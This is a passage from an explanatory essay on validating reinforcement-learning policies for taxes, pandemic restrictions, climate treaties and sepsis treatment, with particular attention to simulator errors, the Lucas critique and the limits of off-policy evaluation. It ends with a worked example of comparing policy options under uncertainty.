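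The game was simplified for human players. Trading was removed because players could not use any of the interfaces the researchers tested, and only building counted as labour. The researchers also divided the tax bracket limits by three because people earned less than the simulated workers. They used one fixed tax schedule, chosen from several that had done well in simulation, without retraining it or involving the planner in the game.

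In the first batch, with 58 people and 51 usable episodes, the learned schedule did significantly better than no taxes on equality times productivity, but only about as well as Saez's formula. Its 16% advantage over the formula in simulation did not reappear. In the second batch, with 51 people and 60 usable episodes, the learned schedule scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

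This is better evidence than another simulation, because people did things that nobody had programmed. Some blocked others' access to resources or trapped them in corners. But the game had no trading, so it lacked the interaction that explains much of the planner's advantage over the formula in simulation. The players also had only half an hour to play and a few dollars at stake, whereas real taxpayers have years to find loopholes and can hire accountants.

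### A pandemic simulator fitted to US data

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applies the two-level method to COVID-19 in the United States. At the lower level, the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. each choose one of ten levels of restrictions and can change it at most once every 28 days. At the upper level, the federal government sets direct payments of up to about $55 per person per day.

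Each US state has its own epidemic, with susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated people. Its infection rate is a linear function of the restrictions in force 29 days earlier, and its unemployment depends on past changes in restrictions. Trott and colleagues fitted both relations to data from 2020. Each government maximises

F = αH + (1 − α)E,

where H is a health index that falls with deaths, E is an economic index that rises with output, and α is the weight on health. Having no restrictions gives H = 0 and E = 1, and having the strictest gives H = 1 and E = 0.

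The trained policies were log-linear, not deep networks. A policy gives each level of restrictions j a score and chooses it with a probability proportional to the exponential of that score:

P(j) ∝ exp(b_j + Σ W_kj · o_k), summed over the observations o_k.

Each US state has its own constant b_j, but all states share the weights W. If one level scores 1 point more than another, the policy is 2.7 times as likely to choose it. The weights show how each observation affects the choice. Because the policy is so simple, the study is only indirect evidence about deep networks, which could exploit more complicated errors in a simulator and would be much harder to inspect.

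In the simulator, the learned policies imposed stricter measures early and relaxed them sooner than US states did. Compared with the historical measures, deaths were considerably lower, average unemployment was higher, and federal welfare was 4.7% higher. Welfare rose for 33 of the 51 lower-level governments. One reason it did not rise for the other 18 is that federal payments, which count as a gain to the state that receives them, fell from $630 billion to an average of $35 billion.

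The 4.7% is a percentage of an index, so it does not translate directly into lives or dollars. A rise from 0.600 to 0.628 would be 4.7%, but the same improvement would be a different percentage if the index had a different zero point. Trott and colleagues also set the weights on health in an unusual way, choosing for each government the weight that made its actual decisions in 2020 look best along an assumed trade-off between health and the economy. They point out that anyone using the method in practice would have to decide the priorities first. The choice of priorities can matter more than anything the policy learns. When they made the federal government value health four times as much, average payments rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion.

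Trott and colleagues tested the simulator on data from 2021, which they had not used for fitting. With the historical restrictions as input, it explained 54% of the variance in unemployment and 35% of the variance in deaths. The test covered only restrictions that governments had imposed, not the different ones that the learned policies chose.

The learned policies also benefited from hindsight. They were applied from March 2020, but they had trained in a simulator fitted to data from the rest of that year. Trott and colleagues intend this to represent the scientific knowledge and experience a government would have at the start of a pandemic, but a real government in March 2020 knew much less.

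### What the sensitivity analysis left fixed

Trott and colleagues then varied two of the simulator's assumptions together, multiplying the effect of restrictions on infections by factors from 0.85 to 1.15 and their effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The learned policies kept their advantage for most combinations and lost it only where both effects were far from their fitted values.

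This is more testing than many such studies do, but the comparison favours the learned policies. They could react when infections or unemployment developed differently, while the historical restrictions were replayed unchanged. A governor would also have reacted to deaths rising faster than expected. A simple rule that tightens restrictions when infections pass a threshold would have been a fairer baseline.

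The range for infections is also narrow. If people tired of restrictions and a second lockdown worked half as well as the first, the factor would be 0.5, far outside the grid. And the grid changes only the strength of two effects, so the following assumptions stay the same in every test:

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Each US state has a separate epidemic | Infections that cross state lines, including from a neighbour that reopens early |
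| A given level of restrictions always has the same effect | Fatigue, and any influence of earlier lockdowns |
| All governments maximise their own welfare index | Elections, mistakes and other motives |
| Only restrictions change the infection rate | People who stay at home because they are afraid |
| There is one variant, and immunity is complete and permanent | New variants and reinfection |
| Measures affect everyone in a US state equally | Differences between jobs, ages and incomes |

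Trott and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, some of which could reverse the recommendation. For example, if infections crossed state lines, a US state that imposed strict early measures might lose much of the benefit to infections from its neighbours, and might do better to wait for them to act.

Because the weights were readable, Trott and colleagues also noticed that the learned policies shifted strongly towards looser restrictions as time passed, even if nothing else changed. Every episode began on 22 March 2020 and vaccines always arrived the following January, so elapsed time was a reliable cue in training but would be misleading if vaccines came late. They might not have noticed this problem in a deep network. They suggest that users could make a policy rely less on elapsed time, or not at all. They call the study a proof of concept and do not endorse using its policies for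 real decisions.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have known a more general version of this problem, the Lucas critique, since the 1970s. Robert Lucas argued that a relation fitted under one public policy may change under another, because people adjust to the new rules and to what they expect next.

Suppose every past closure lasted about four weeks. Employers kept most of their staff, because hiring new people would have cost more than four weeks of idle wages, and unemployment rose by 2 percentage points each time. A simulator fitted to these records would predict a similar rise for any closure, so a policy trained in it might recommend a single twelve-week closure. But once employers expect twelve weeks, they dismiss people in the first week, and unemployment rises by 8 points. The 2-point estimate was correct for short closures, so more data on them would have made it more precise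 without correcting the prediction for long ones.

Multiplying an effect by a constant in a sensitivity analysis does not fully address this, because the error depends on the policy. Here it is zero for a four-week closure and large for a twelve-week one.

Zheng and colleagues state that the AI Economist does not suffer from the Lucas critique, since its workers learn new behaviour whenever taxes change. This is true only for the responses available to the workers, who can work less, trade differently or move income between years, but cannot emigrate, hide income or vote the government out. The method replaces the assumption that old behaviour will continue with the assumptions that the designers have given the workers realistic goals and options, and that real people will find similar responses.

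The critique applies more strongly to the pandemic study. In its simulation, governments respond strategically to one another, but residents do not act strategically. Infections and unemployment follow equations fitted to data from 2020, so a simulated household that starts receiving $55 per person per day does not change how it looks for work.

Researchers can check for this problem by testing a learned policy in simulators that make different assumptions about behaviour. Rawat describes a 2024 study by Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Taenzer, who trained interest-rate rules in a simulator fitted to US data from 1987 to 2007. The simpler learned rule reduced the central bank's loss, a measure of how far the economy was from its targets, by more than 35% compared with common rules. They then tested the learned rules in eleven economic models built by other researchers, and inflation and output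 varied less than under a standard rule. All eleven models could share a mistake, but the rules evidently did not depend on the errors of the simulator they were trained in.

### Climate negotiations

In climate policy, the agents who respond are other governments. Each country pays for its own emission cuts while all countries share the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to others. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents RICE-N, a simulator in which regions of the world learn to negotiate. It combines a climate model with an economic model. In each five-year step, the regions negotiate, then choose how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import and what tariffs to set.

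They compare two sets of negotiating rules with a version that has no negotiation:

- **Bilateral Negotiation:** each region offers every other region a deal, promising one rate of emission cuts and asking for another. A region must then meet the highest rate in any deal it has accepted.
- **Basic Club:** regions propose a common rate, and those that accept it form a club. Members put tariffs on goods from regions that cut emissions less.

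Both sets of rules significantly reduced warming in the simulator with a small drop in production, and spread the costs of cutting emissions more equitably. Rawat adds that the club sustained itself in the versions tested, though Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform tariffs could act as a carbon tax on developing regions. In both cases the simulator forces regions to keep their promises, so the results show what regions agree to but not whether they would comply.

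*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) studies compliance directly. In its simulation, four identical countries propose methane deals each year from 2016 to 2085, accept or reject them, and then choose their actual cuts. A country that cuts less than it agreed receives a penalty, and the study tests penalties of different sizes.

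Without a penalty, the agreements had little effect. The countries' total reward was lower than the −87.12 they got under a fixed plan in which all made the same effort. In a test where one country left that plan and cut less, its own reward improved from −21.78 to −21.69, while the reward of each of the other three fell to −21.87. The table shows the ranges over three training runs, with medium climate damage.

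| Penalty | Total reward | Peak warming, °C | Accepted proposals per country | Average effort in accepted proposals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56 | – | – |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 21 to 121 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 | 3 to 138 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0 to 117 | 0.00 to 0.32 |

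Countries broke some of their commitments when the penalty was low and none when it was medium. When the penalty was high, they avoided ambitious promises, and the total reward was lower. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that penalties improve compliance but can discourage countries from committing to much.

### Similar rewards from very different treaties

Under the medium penalty, total reward and peak warming were almost the same across runs, but the number of accepted proposals per country ranged from 3 to 138, out of a maximum of 210 (three a year for 70 years). Some of this spread may be between countries in the same run. But the countries have identical costs and damages, so differences in their interests can't explain it.

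Part of the variation means little, because a proposal can ask for no effort. Where the average effort was 0.19, at least 62% of the accepted proposals must have asked for none, since the smallest effort above zero is 0.5. But the total effort that countries agreed to also varied, from 1.5 to 53.

There may be many stable arrangements that are about equally good, in which case a government cannot use the simulator to choose among them. Or the agreements may have affected rewards so little that training left them largely to chance. Under the high penalty, at least one country had no accepted proposals, yet warming was about as low as in the other runs with penalties. A useful test would be to retrain one country while holding the other countries' policies fixed. If that country could do better, the arrangement was not stable.

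A single run is therefore almost worthless as a treaty plan. An adviser who saw only one run might recommend a dense network of commitments if it was the run with the most agreements, or conclude that a handful is enough if it was the one with the fewest. Warming was lower with penalties in every run, so that result is a better basis for advice, but a result that appears in three runs out of three could still be absent from up to 63% of runs, at 95% confidence.

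A negotiating policy also has to work with partners it did not train with. One country's policy may depend on how the other countries' policies happened to behave in its training run. Testers could combine policies from different runs and check whether they still cooperate, though real governments would differ even more from the partners each policy trained with.

### Exploring responses or predicting them

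Supporters see these simulators as a way to explore how others might respond before a government commits to a policy. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues argue that older methods have to assume how countries behave, while learning agents can discover free-riding or cooperation for themselves. In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations*, Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) regard the method as a supplement to existing tools. They note that the United Nations lists 29 climate-economy models it already uses, and such models often represent behaviour poorly. A new simulator may therefore be useful even if it is far from accurate.

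Exploring policies in a simulator is most useful when it produces a result that people can check without the simulator. For example, the simulated workers learned to lower their taxes by alternating high and low incomes, and simple arithmetic confirms that this saves money. An official who learns of the loophole this way can close it even if the rest of the simulated economy is unrealistic.

Sceptics doubt that the numerical results of these studies mean much. Rawat points out that most such studies stop training once the policies stop changing, which does not prove that the agents have reached an equilibrium. He also notes that the AI Economist and two other well-known studies did not test whether different starting points lead to different results. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues draw only qualitative conclusions about how agreements work and make no quantitative predictions about countries.

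The choice of goals can also decide the outcome. In Rudd-Jones and colleagues' simulator, countries that shared a goal reached a sustainable future in over 90% of test episodes, but they rarely did so when their goals conflicted. When one of two countries felt less of the damage from warming, it received more reward and the pair succeeded less often, even though its reward formula had not changed. A recommendation based on the cooperative version would leave out conflicting goals, the main difficulty of climate policy.

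Qualitative conclusions can be wrong too. *AI4GCC* (2023), an entry in a competition that used an early version of RICE-N, found practically no correlation between tariffs or trade and the climate and economic scores. Only the savings rate and the rate of emission cuts mattered. This was caused by the way the simulator calculated its scores, so it doesn't show that trade measures have no effect on climate cooperation. Researchers need to check that a simulator allows the opposite result before drawing even a general lesson from it.

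### Language models as simulated citizens

A newer approach uses language models to simulate how people respond to a policy. The researcher gives each agent a profile, such as an age, a job and a political view, and asks how that person would react. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how adults with different skills judge Canada's AI strategy, lists earlier simulations, including one of a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents and one of campaigns against vaccine hesitancy. Such agents can react to measures that no country has tried, and researchers don't have to write equations for their behaviour. But in the vaccine study, agents with profiles drawn from census data sometimes acted inconsistently with them.

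Validation is often weak. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites a review in which 15 of 35 studies relied only on subjective judgements of whether the agents were realistic. It also cites evidence that groups of language-model agents drift towards consensus. In one of its simulations, of a US programme to share AI computing resources, agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership with each other, whereas the real companies had made separate commitments to the government.

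Agents can match a population's average and still be misleading. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which simulated survey answers matched broad averages but varied too little and changed with the prompt's wording.

A simulation with too little variation between people can predict that an epidemic will shrink when it will actually grow. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect four others, and that the chance of contact between two people is proportional to the product of their activity levels. During a lockdown, 70% of people cut their activity by 90% and the other 30% change nothing, so average activity falls to 0.37. If every simulated person has an activity of 0.37, each case leads to 4 × 0.37² = 0.55 new cases and the epidemic shrinks. In the real population, each case leads to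 4 × (0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 1²) = 1.23 new cases and the epidemic grows.

The most direct test of a simulation is to repeat something that real people have already done. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses a 2017 exercise in South Korea, in which a panel of citizens debated whether to complete two nuclear reactors. The researchers built agents from the panel members' first survey answers, put the agents through the same process, and compared them with the real panel at each stage. They argue that using agents to find arguments requires different validation from using them to predict a population's views. An argument can be worth considering even if no real citizen would have made it, but a forecast of public opinion has to be right about how many people hold each view.

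Even a close match with a past event does not show how people would react to a new measure. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, stress that nobody can observe what would have happened under the measures a government did not choose. They add that records about marginalised groups partly reflect past discrimination, so a simulation that matches those records may only reproduce it. They want the people concerned to help design and check the simulation, and someone other than the commissioning organisation to control its validation. They also warn that an accurate simulation can be dangerous. One that predicts how immigrants respond to social services could help improve those services, or help a hostile government plan deportations.

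A planner trained against simulated citizens could exploit errors in their behaviour, for example by choosing taxes that they accept but real people would resist. According to a 2025 survey cited by Rawat, models trained to imitate human responses are not robust when people know they are being modelled and act strategically. A tax office that trained its planner on such models would face this problem once taxpayers and their accountants learned how it set its rates.

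## Treatment recommendations learned from patient records

Hospitals have records of thousands of patients with the same illness, far more examples than governments have of pandemics or tax reforms. A policy can be trained on these records without experimenting on patients. But its developers can't test it on patients either, so they have to estimate its return from records of doctors' decisions.

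Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, doctors disagree about the right doses, and it can take days to learn whether a patient will survive.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends a dose of fluids and of vasopressors every four hours. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital:

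1. **States.** They summarised each patient's condition every four hours using 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the summaries into 750 groups, and each group became a state.
2. **Actions.** Five levels of fluids and five of vasopressors gave 25 possible actions.
3. **Rewards.** A patient who survived for 90 days earned +100 and one who died earned −100, with a discount factor of 0.99.
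4. **Transitions.** They counted how often each action led from one state to another and left out transitions seen fewer than five times.
5. **Policy.** They computed the action with the highest expected return in each state.

The result is a table with 750 rows, not a deep network, but deep sepsis policies are just as hard to evaluate.

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions from different samples and groupings of the data, then tested the most promising one on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. They estimated its return at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, but recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The researchers concluded that the AI Clinician's choices were reliably better than the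 doctors' on average, but called for clinical trials.

The estimate looks too good. Without discounting, a return of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients die, whereas 16% of these patients died in hospital. Discounting makes the implied mortality even lower. Halving the number of deaths through better dosing of two existing treatments would be extraordinary.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from decisions made under another policy. Rawat calls the policy under study the target policy and the one that produced the data the behaviour policy, which here is whatever the doctors did.

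A common method is importance sampling, the same correction that testers use after a directed search for failures. Here it gives more weight to patients whose treatment matches what the target policy would have chosen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimator as

estimated return = (1/N) · Σ wₙ · Gₙ, summed over all N patients,

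where Gₙ is patient n's actual return. The weight is a product over all the decisions t in that patient's treatment:

wₙ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π is the probability that the target policy would take the recorded action in that state, and b is the probability that the doctors would.

Suppose a patient's treatment involved two dosing decisions, and the patient received the dose the policy recommends both times. Doctors choose that dose in half of such cases at the first decision and in a fifth at the second. The patient's weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10, because on average nine similar patients received a different dose at least once. If the policy always recommends a single action, the weight is zero for any patient whose treatment differed from the recommendation even once.

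Few patients are left after many decisions, because a patient counts only if doctors followed the recommendation every time. The table shows how many of 3,855 patients would remain if doctors followed each recommendation with the same probability.

| Chance of agreement per decision | After 1 decision | After 5 | After 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,470 | 2,276 | 980 |
| 70% | 2,699 | 648 | 37 |
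| 50% | 1,928 | 120 | 0.5 |

Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their learned policy on 3,855 test patients with an average of 13 decisions each. On average, only 25 of these patients counted toward the estimate of the policy's performance, and those had an average of 3.7 decisions. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients counted. The estimate for the learned policy therefore rests on a few unusual patients with short stays.

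Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the patients' weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns but adds bias. The AI Clinician's evaluation used this method and also assumed that the policy would take a different action 1% of the time, so that no patient's weight was zero. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a patient whose clinicians departed once from the policy's preferred action gets about 1/2,400 of the weight of an otherwise identical patient whose clinicians always followed it.

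### Two assumptions

Off-policy evaluation needs overlap, meaning that doctors must sometimes have taken the recommended action in the same state. Researchers can partly check this by counting how often doctors did so.

It also requires that there be no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the recorded state must include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half of them look sicker to the doctor at the bedside. Doctors give a vasopressor to 400 of the 500 sicker patients and to 100 of the others. The drug lowers the risk of death from 40% to 32% in the sicker patients and from 10% to 8% in the others. But 27% of the treated patients die, compared with 16% of the untreated ones. A policy learned from these records would avoid a drug that lowers the risk of death in both groups, and more records of the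 same kind would not correct the error.

Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every confounder, so people who know the disease have to judge whether they do. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review, notes that the data rarely include every confounder, partly because records leave out doctors' overall impressions of their patients.

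### Disputes over the evidence

Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, published their warnings five months before it. With one estimator, a policy of never treating anyone seemed to beat every alternative. This happened because the estimate for that policy counted only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

A popular kind of graph plots mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses. Policies that chose doses at random or never treated anyone produced much the same U-shaped curve, with its lowest point near zero, as a policy whose recommendations seem good. This happened because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and because most of the recommended doses were so small that they were almost indistinguishable from zero on the graph. The AI Clinician's evidence that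 mortality was lowest near its recommended doses is therefore weak.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that giving no drugs also had a higher estimated return than the doctors' treatment in most of the AI Clinician's 500 versions. They built their own system from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Its estimated return was also well above the doctors', but it recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours.

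Critics argued that a policy can look good by disagreeing with doctors in hard cases, because the evaluation then ignores the deaths among those patients. They also criticised the division of treatment into four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure falls and a vasopressor restores it within four hours, the average pressure for that step may look normal, and the policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. The results also differed between databases. Receiving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with almost double the mortality in Boston but made no apparent difference in the other hospitals.

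In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that their system was a proof of concept and far from ready to recommend doses to patients. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used different patients and a different model, and that one patient proves little. They defended rewarding survival instead of blood pressure, because treatments that improve short-term measurements can worsen survival.

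They agreed that the no-drug estimate came from the healthiest patients. But they argued that if the same bias had affected the AI Clinician, it would have recommended no drugs, whereas it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This rules out the simplest version of the problem, but the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations could still have been healthier in ways the records didn't include.

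In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues present this as a safety feature, but 5% is a low threshold for evaluation. If doctors choose the recommended action 5% of the time in each of three successive states, only one patient in 8,000 matches all three. They also report in their reply that the model predicted 22.47% mortality in a simulation, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. The simulation followed the doctors' policy, so it does not test predictions about the AI Clinician's policy.

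### Small modelling choices, different treatment

Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the procedure on the same data with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and on 14% with 200 states.

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) ran a broader sensitivity analysis in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, using a deep Q-network trained on data from 7,956 sepsis patients. Their baseline used one-hour steps, included earlier treatment in the state, and based each reward on the change in predicted risk of death.

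| Change from the baseline | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|
| Leave out earlier treatment | Vasopressors at every step; 1.6 to 1.8 times as much vasopressor and 1.7 to 3.1 times as much fluid |
| Four-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often; fluids alone 34% less often |
| Reward survival time and final condition | High fluid doses more often; with one weighting, the maximum dose 40% of the time |
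| Another network for summarising the patient's history | Fluids significantly more often |
| Another random seed | Similar fluids but different vasopressor doses, with similar estimated returns |

The first result probably occurs because patients who have already had a lot of fluid benefit less from more of it, and doctors tend to give them less. The policy can't learn this if the state leaves out past doses, so further treatment looks better than it is. Lu and colleagues note that all three earlier deep Q-network studies of sepsis had left out past doses.

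They found no such reason to prefer one network or seed over another. Even the baseline policy treated the wrong patients aggressively. It was several times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to mildly ill patients. It rarely gave the most severely ill patients the maximum doses of both treatments, though doctors commonly did.

The table compares how often each policy recommends each dose across all patients. Two policies could have identical totals but recommend the doses to different patients, so their recommendations for individual patients may differ more than the table shows. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that many versions share, then asking specialists to assess them and epidemiologists to estimate their effects with more stable methods.

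### A narrower question and 227 other hospitals

Patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may add vasopressin later. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 3,608 patients in California to make one decision each hour: whether to start vasopressin. They then evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

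The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 for the doctors. After adjustment for recorded differences, treatment that matched the policy was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

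This is much stronger evidence than there was for the AI Clinician, because there were only two actions and the direction of the result was similar in three databases. But the result depended on some modelling choices. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or with equal weights for all parts of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the reduction in odds shrank to 9%, with an interval that included no effect.

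Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated how strong unmeasured confounding would have to be to explain the result. A factor that made patients about 1.46 times as likely both to receive matching treatment and to survive could be enough. Applying the same formula to the weaker end of the confidence interval gives about 1.27. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, list several plausible confounders missing from the data, including whether patients received the right antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection.

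Murray and colleagues also question the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 whenever the norepinephrine dose fell, so twenty reductions could offset a death. Vasopressin is known to reduce the need for norepinephrine, so this reward favours vasopressin even if the drug saves no lives. The separate analysis of deaths avoids this problem but is still confounded.

Randomised trials are less encouraging. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that adding vasopressin did not improve overall survival in VASST, a trial of 778 patients, though there were signs of a benefit in less severe shock. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the risk of death was 5% lower, with an interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. However, those trials tested whether to give the drug, not the policy's timing.

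### Testing advice on doctors and patients

A doctor can ignore or change a recommendation, so the policy's own return does not measure what happens when doctors use it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, using a system that estimates the risk of death under 12 treatment combinations. In records of 6,928 patients, weighted importance sampling favoured the system over doctors overall, but the advantage was significantly smaller, and may have been negative, in two groups of complex cases.

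Next, 228 critical-care physicians chose treatments for six complex written cases, for which five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time. Those who saw a single recommendation did so 56% of the time, although always following it would have been optimal only 32% of the time. When the advice was poor, many chose a better treatment that was close to the recommended one.

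The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and it was measured by expert ratings rather than patient outcomes. A list of options to avoid gave 43%, significantly worse than the single recommendation. This suggests that how a hospital presents advice can matter as well as how good the advice is.

Evidence from patients is still scarce. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review published in September 2026, found that most AI models for intensive care were still in development or validation, with limited prospective use. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to introduce their policy in clinical settings.

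*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes a trial of when to start vasopressin, the question that OVISS raised. In the trial, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between two rules. One recommends vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other waits until 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support earlier vasopressin. But the trial doesn't test the learned policy, so another trial would be needed to show that the policy is better than a fixed threshold.

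Sepsis alerts, which predict illness but don't recommend doses, show why outside testing matters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model detected only 33% of cases in an independent evaluation. Another system, TREWS, was evaluated prospectively in over 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on its alerts within three hours than when they did not. But doctors chose which alerts to act on, so the lower mortality may reflect differences between the patients.

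### What a clinician can do with the evidence

| Evidence | Reasonable use |
|---|---|
| High estimated return on past records | Review cases where the policy and doctors disagree, and choose questions for research |
| Recommendation that survives changes in modelling | Ask specialists whether it makes sense, and estimate its effect with simpler methods |
| Good results on records from other hospitals | Design a trial; at most, give the result some weight where guidelines leave the choice open |
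| Experiment with written cases | Decide how to present advice in a trial |
| Successful randomised trial of a fixed threshold | Use that threshold for similar patients |
| Successful randomised trial of the policy | Use the tested version in similar hospitals, with doctors as free to overrule it as they were in the trial |

OVISS belongs in the third row. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026) notes that guidelines suggest adding vasopressin at norepinephrine doses of about 0.25 to 0.50. A doctor who is undecided at 0.25 could reasonably treat OVISS as a weak reason to start vasopressin, but it does not justify a hospital rule that gives the drug to nearly nine in ten patients with septic shock.

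## From test results to a recommendation

A doctor can treat a learned policy's recommendation as one weak reason among several and still decide each case separately. A ministry that adopts a policy for an epidemic commits millions of people to it at once, so it needs to know how the policy compares with the alternatives and what conditions would change the result.

### A procedure for comparing options

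The comparison takes six steps:

1. State the decision, who will make it, and what else they could do.
2. Run current practice and a simple rule in the same simulations as the learned policy.
3. List the uncertain numbers, with a range for each, and the rival structures, such as permanent immunity and immunity that fades.
4. Test the finished policy across combinations of these, then retrain it under different assumptions and test the new versions too.
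5. Find the conditions under which its advantage disappears.
6. Judge, with evidence from outside the simulator, whether those conditions could occur.

In the second step, current practice has to be able to react, unlike the historical restrictions in the pandemic study.

In the fourth step, testing the finished policy shows what happens if the ministry adopts it and the assumptions are wrong, while retraining shows whether the advice itself depends on the assumptions. Suppose training with permanent immunity produces a policy that lets the first wave run, while training with fading immunity produces one that suppresses it. The advice then depends on the immunity assumption, and asking an immunologist whether immunity fades would help the ministry more than another training run.

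Retrained policies also need tests in the simulators they were not trained in. With three rival simulators, training one policy in each and testing every policy in all three gives nine results. The three results from testing a policy in its own training simulator are the least informative, because the policy may have learned to exploit that simulator's errors.

The last two steps look for failures because failures are easier to establish. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) point out that in climate policy, a learned solution can only be as valid as its simulator, and confirming that a path is the best one is very hard. Recognising a path that leads somewhere dangerous can be easier, and they consider a map of such paths valuable in itself.

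### One table, three recommendations

Suppose a ministry has carried out the first five steps for an epidemic policy. Its simple rule tightens restrictions whenever hospital admissions pass a threshold. The table gives invented figures for each option's gain over current practice, in points on the ministry's index of health and economic outcomes.

| | As calibrated | Weak compliance | Fast spread | Both |
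|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learned policy | 10 | 4 | 1 | −15 |
| Simple rule | 6 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Current practice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three common criteria give three different answers:

| | Weighted mean | Largest regret | Worst gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | **6.0** | 15 | −15 |
| Simple rule | 4.8 | **4** | −1 |
| Current practice | 0 | 10 | **0** |

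The learned policy has the best mean. The simple rule has the smallest maximum regret, because it is at most 4 points behind the best option in any scenario. The learned policy is 15 points behind when compliance is weak and the virus spreads fast, and current practice is 10 points behind when the calibration is right. Current practice has the best worst case, since both alternatives can do worse than it does.

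The tests supply the first table, but they can't determine which column of the second table to use. That choice depends on how large a loss the ministry will risk for a higher average, which is a value judgement. People accountable to those who would bear the loss should make that judgement, not the team that trained the policy.

The weights are a different kind of judgement, because they concern facts. Evidence can improve them but will rarely settle them, so it helps to calculate how much they could change before the recommendation does. If probability shifts from the first scenario to the last, the simple rule has a better mean result than the learned policy once the last scenario's probability passes about 17%. Few epidemiologists would claim they could distinguish a 10% chance of such a combination from a 17% chance.

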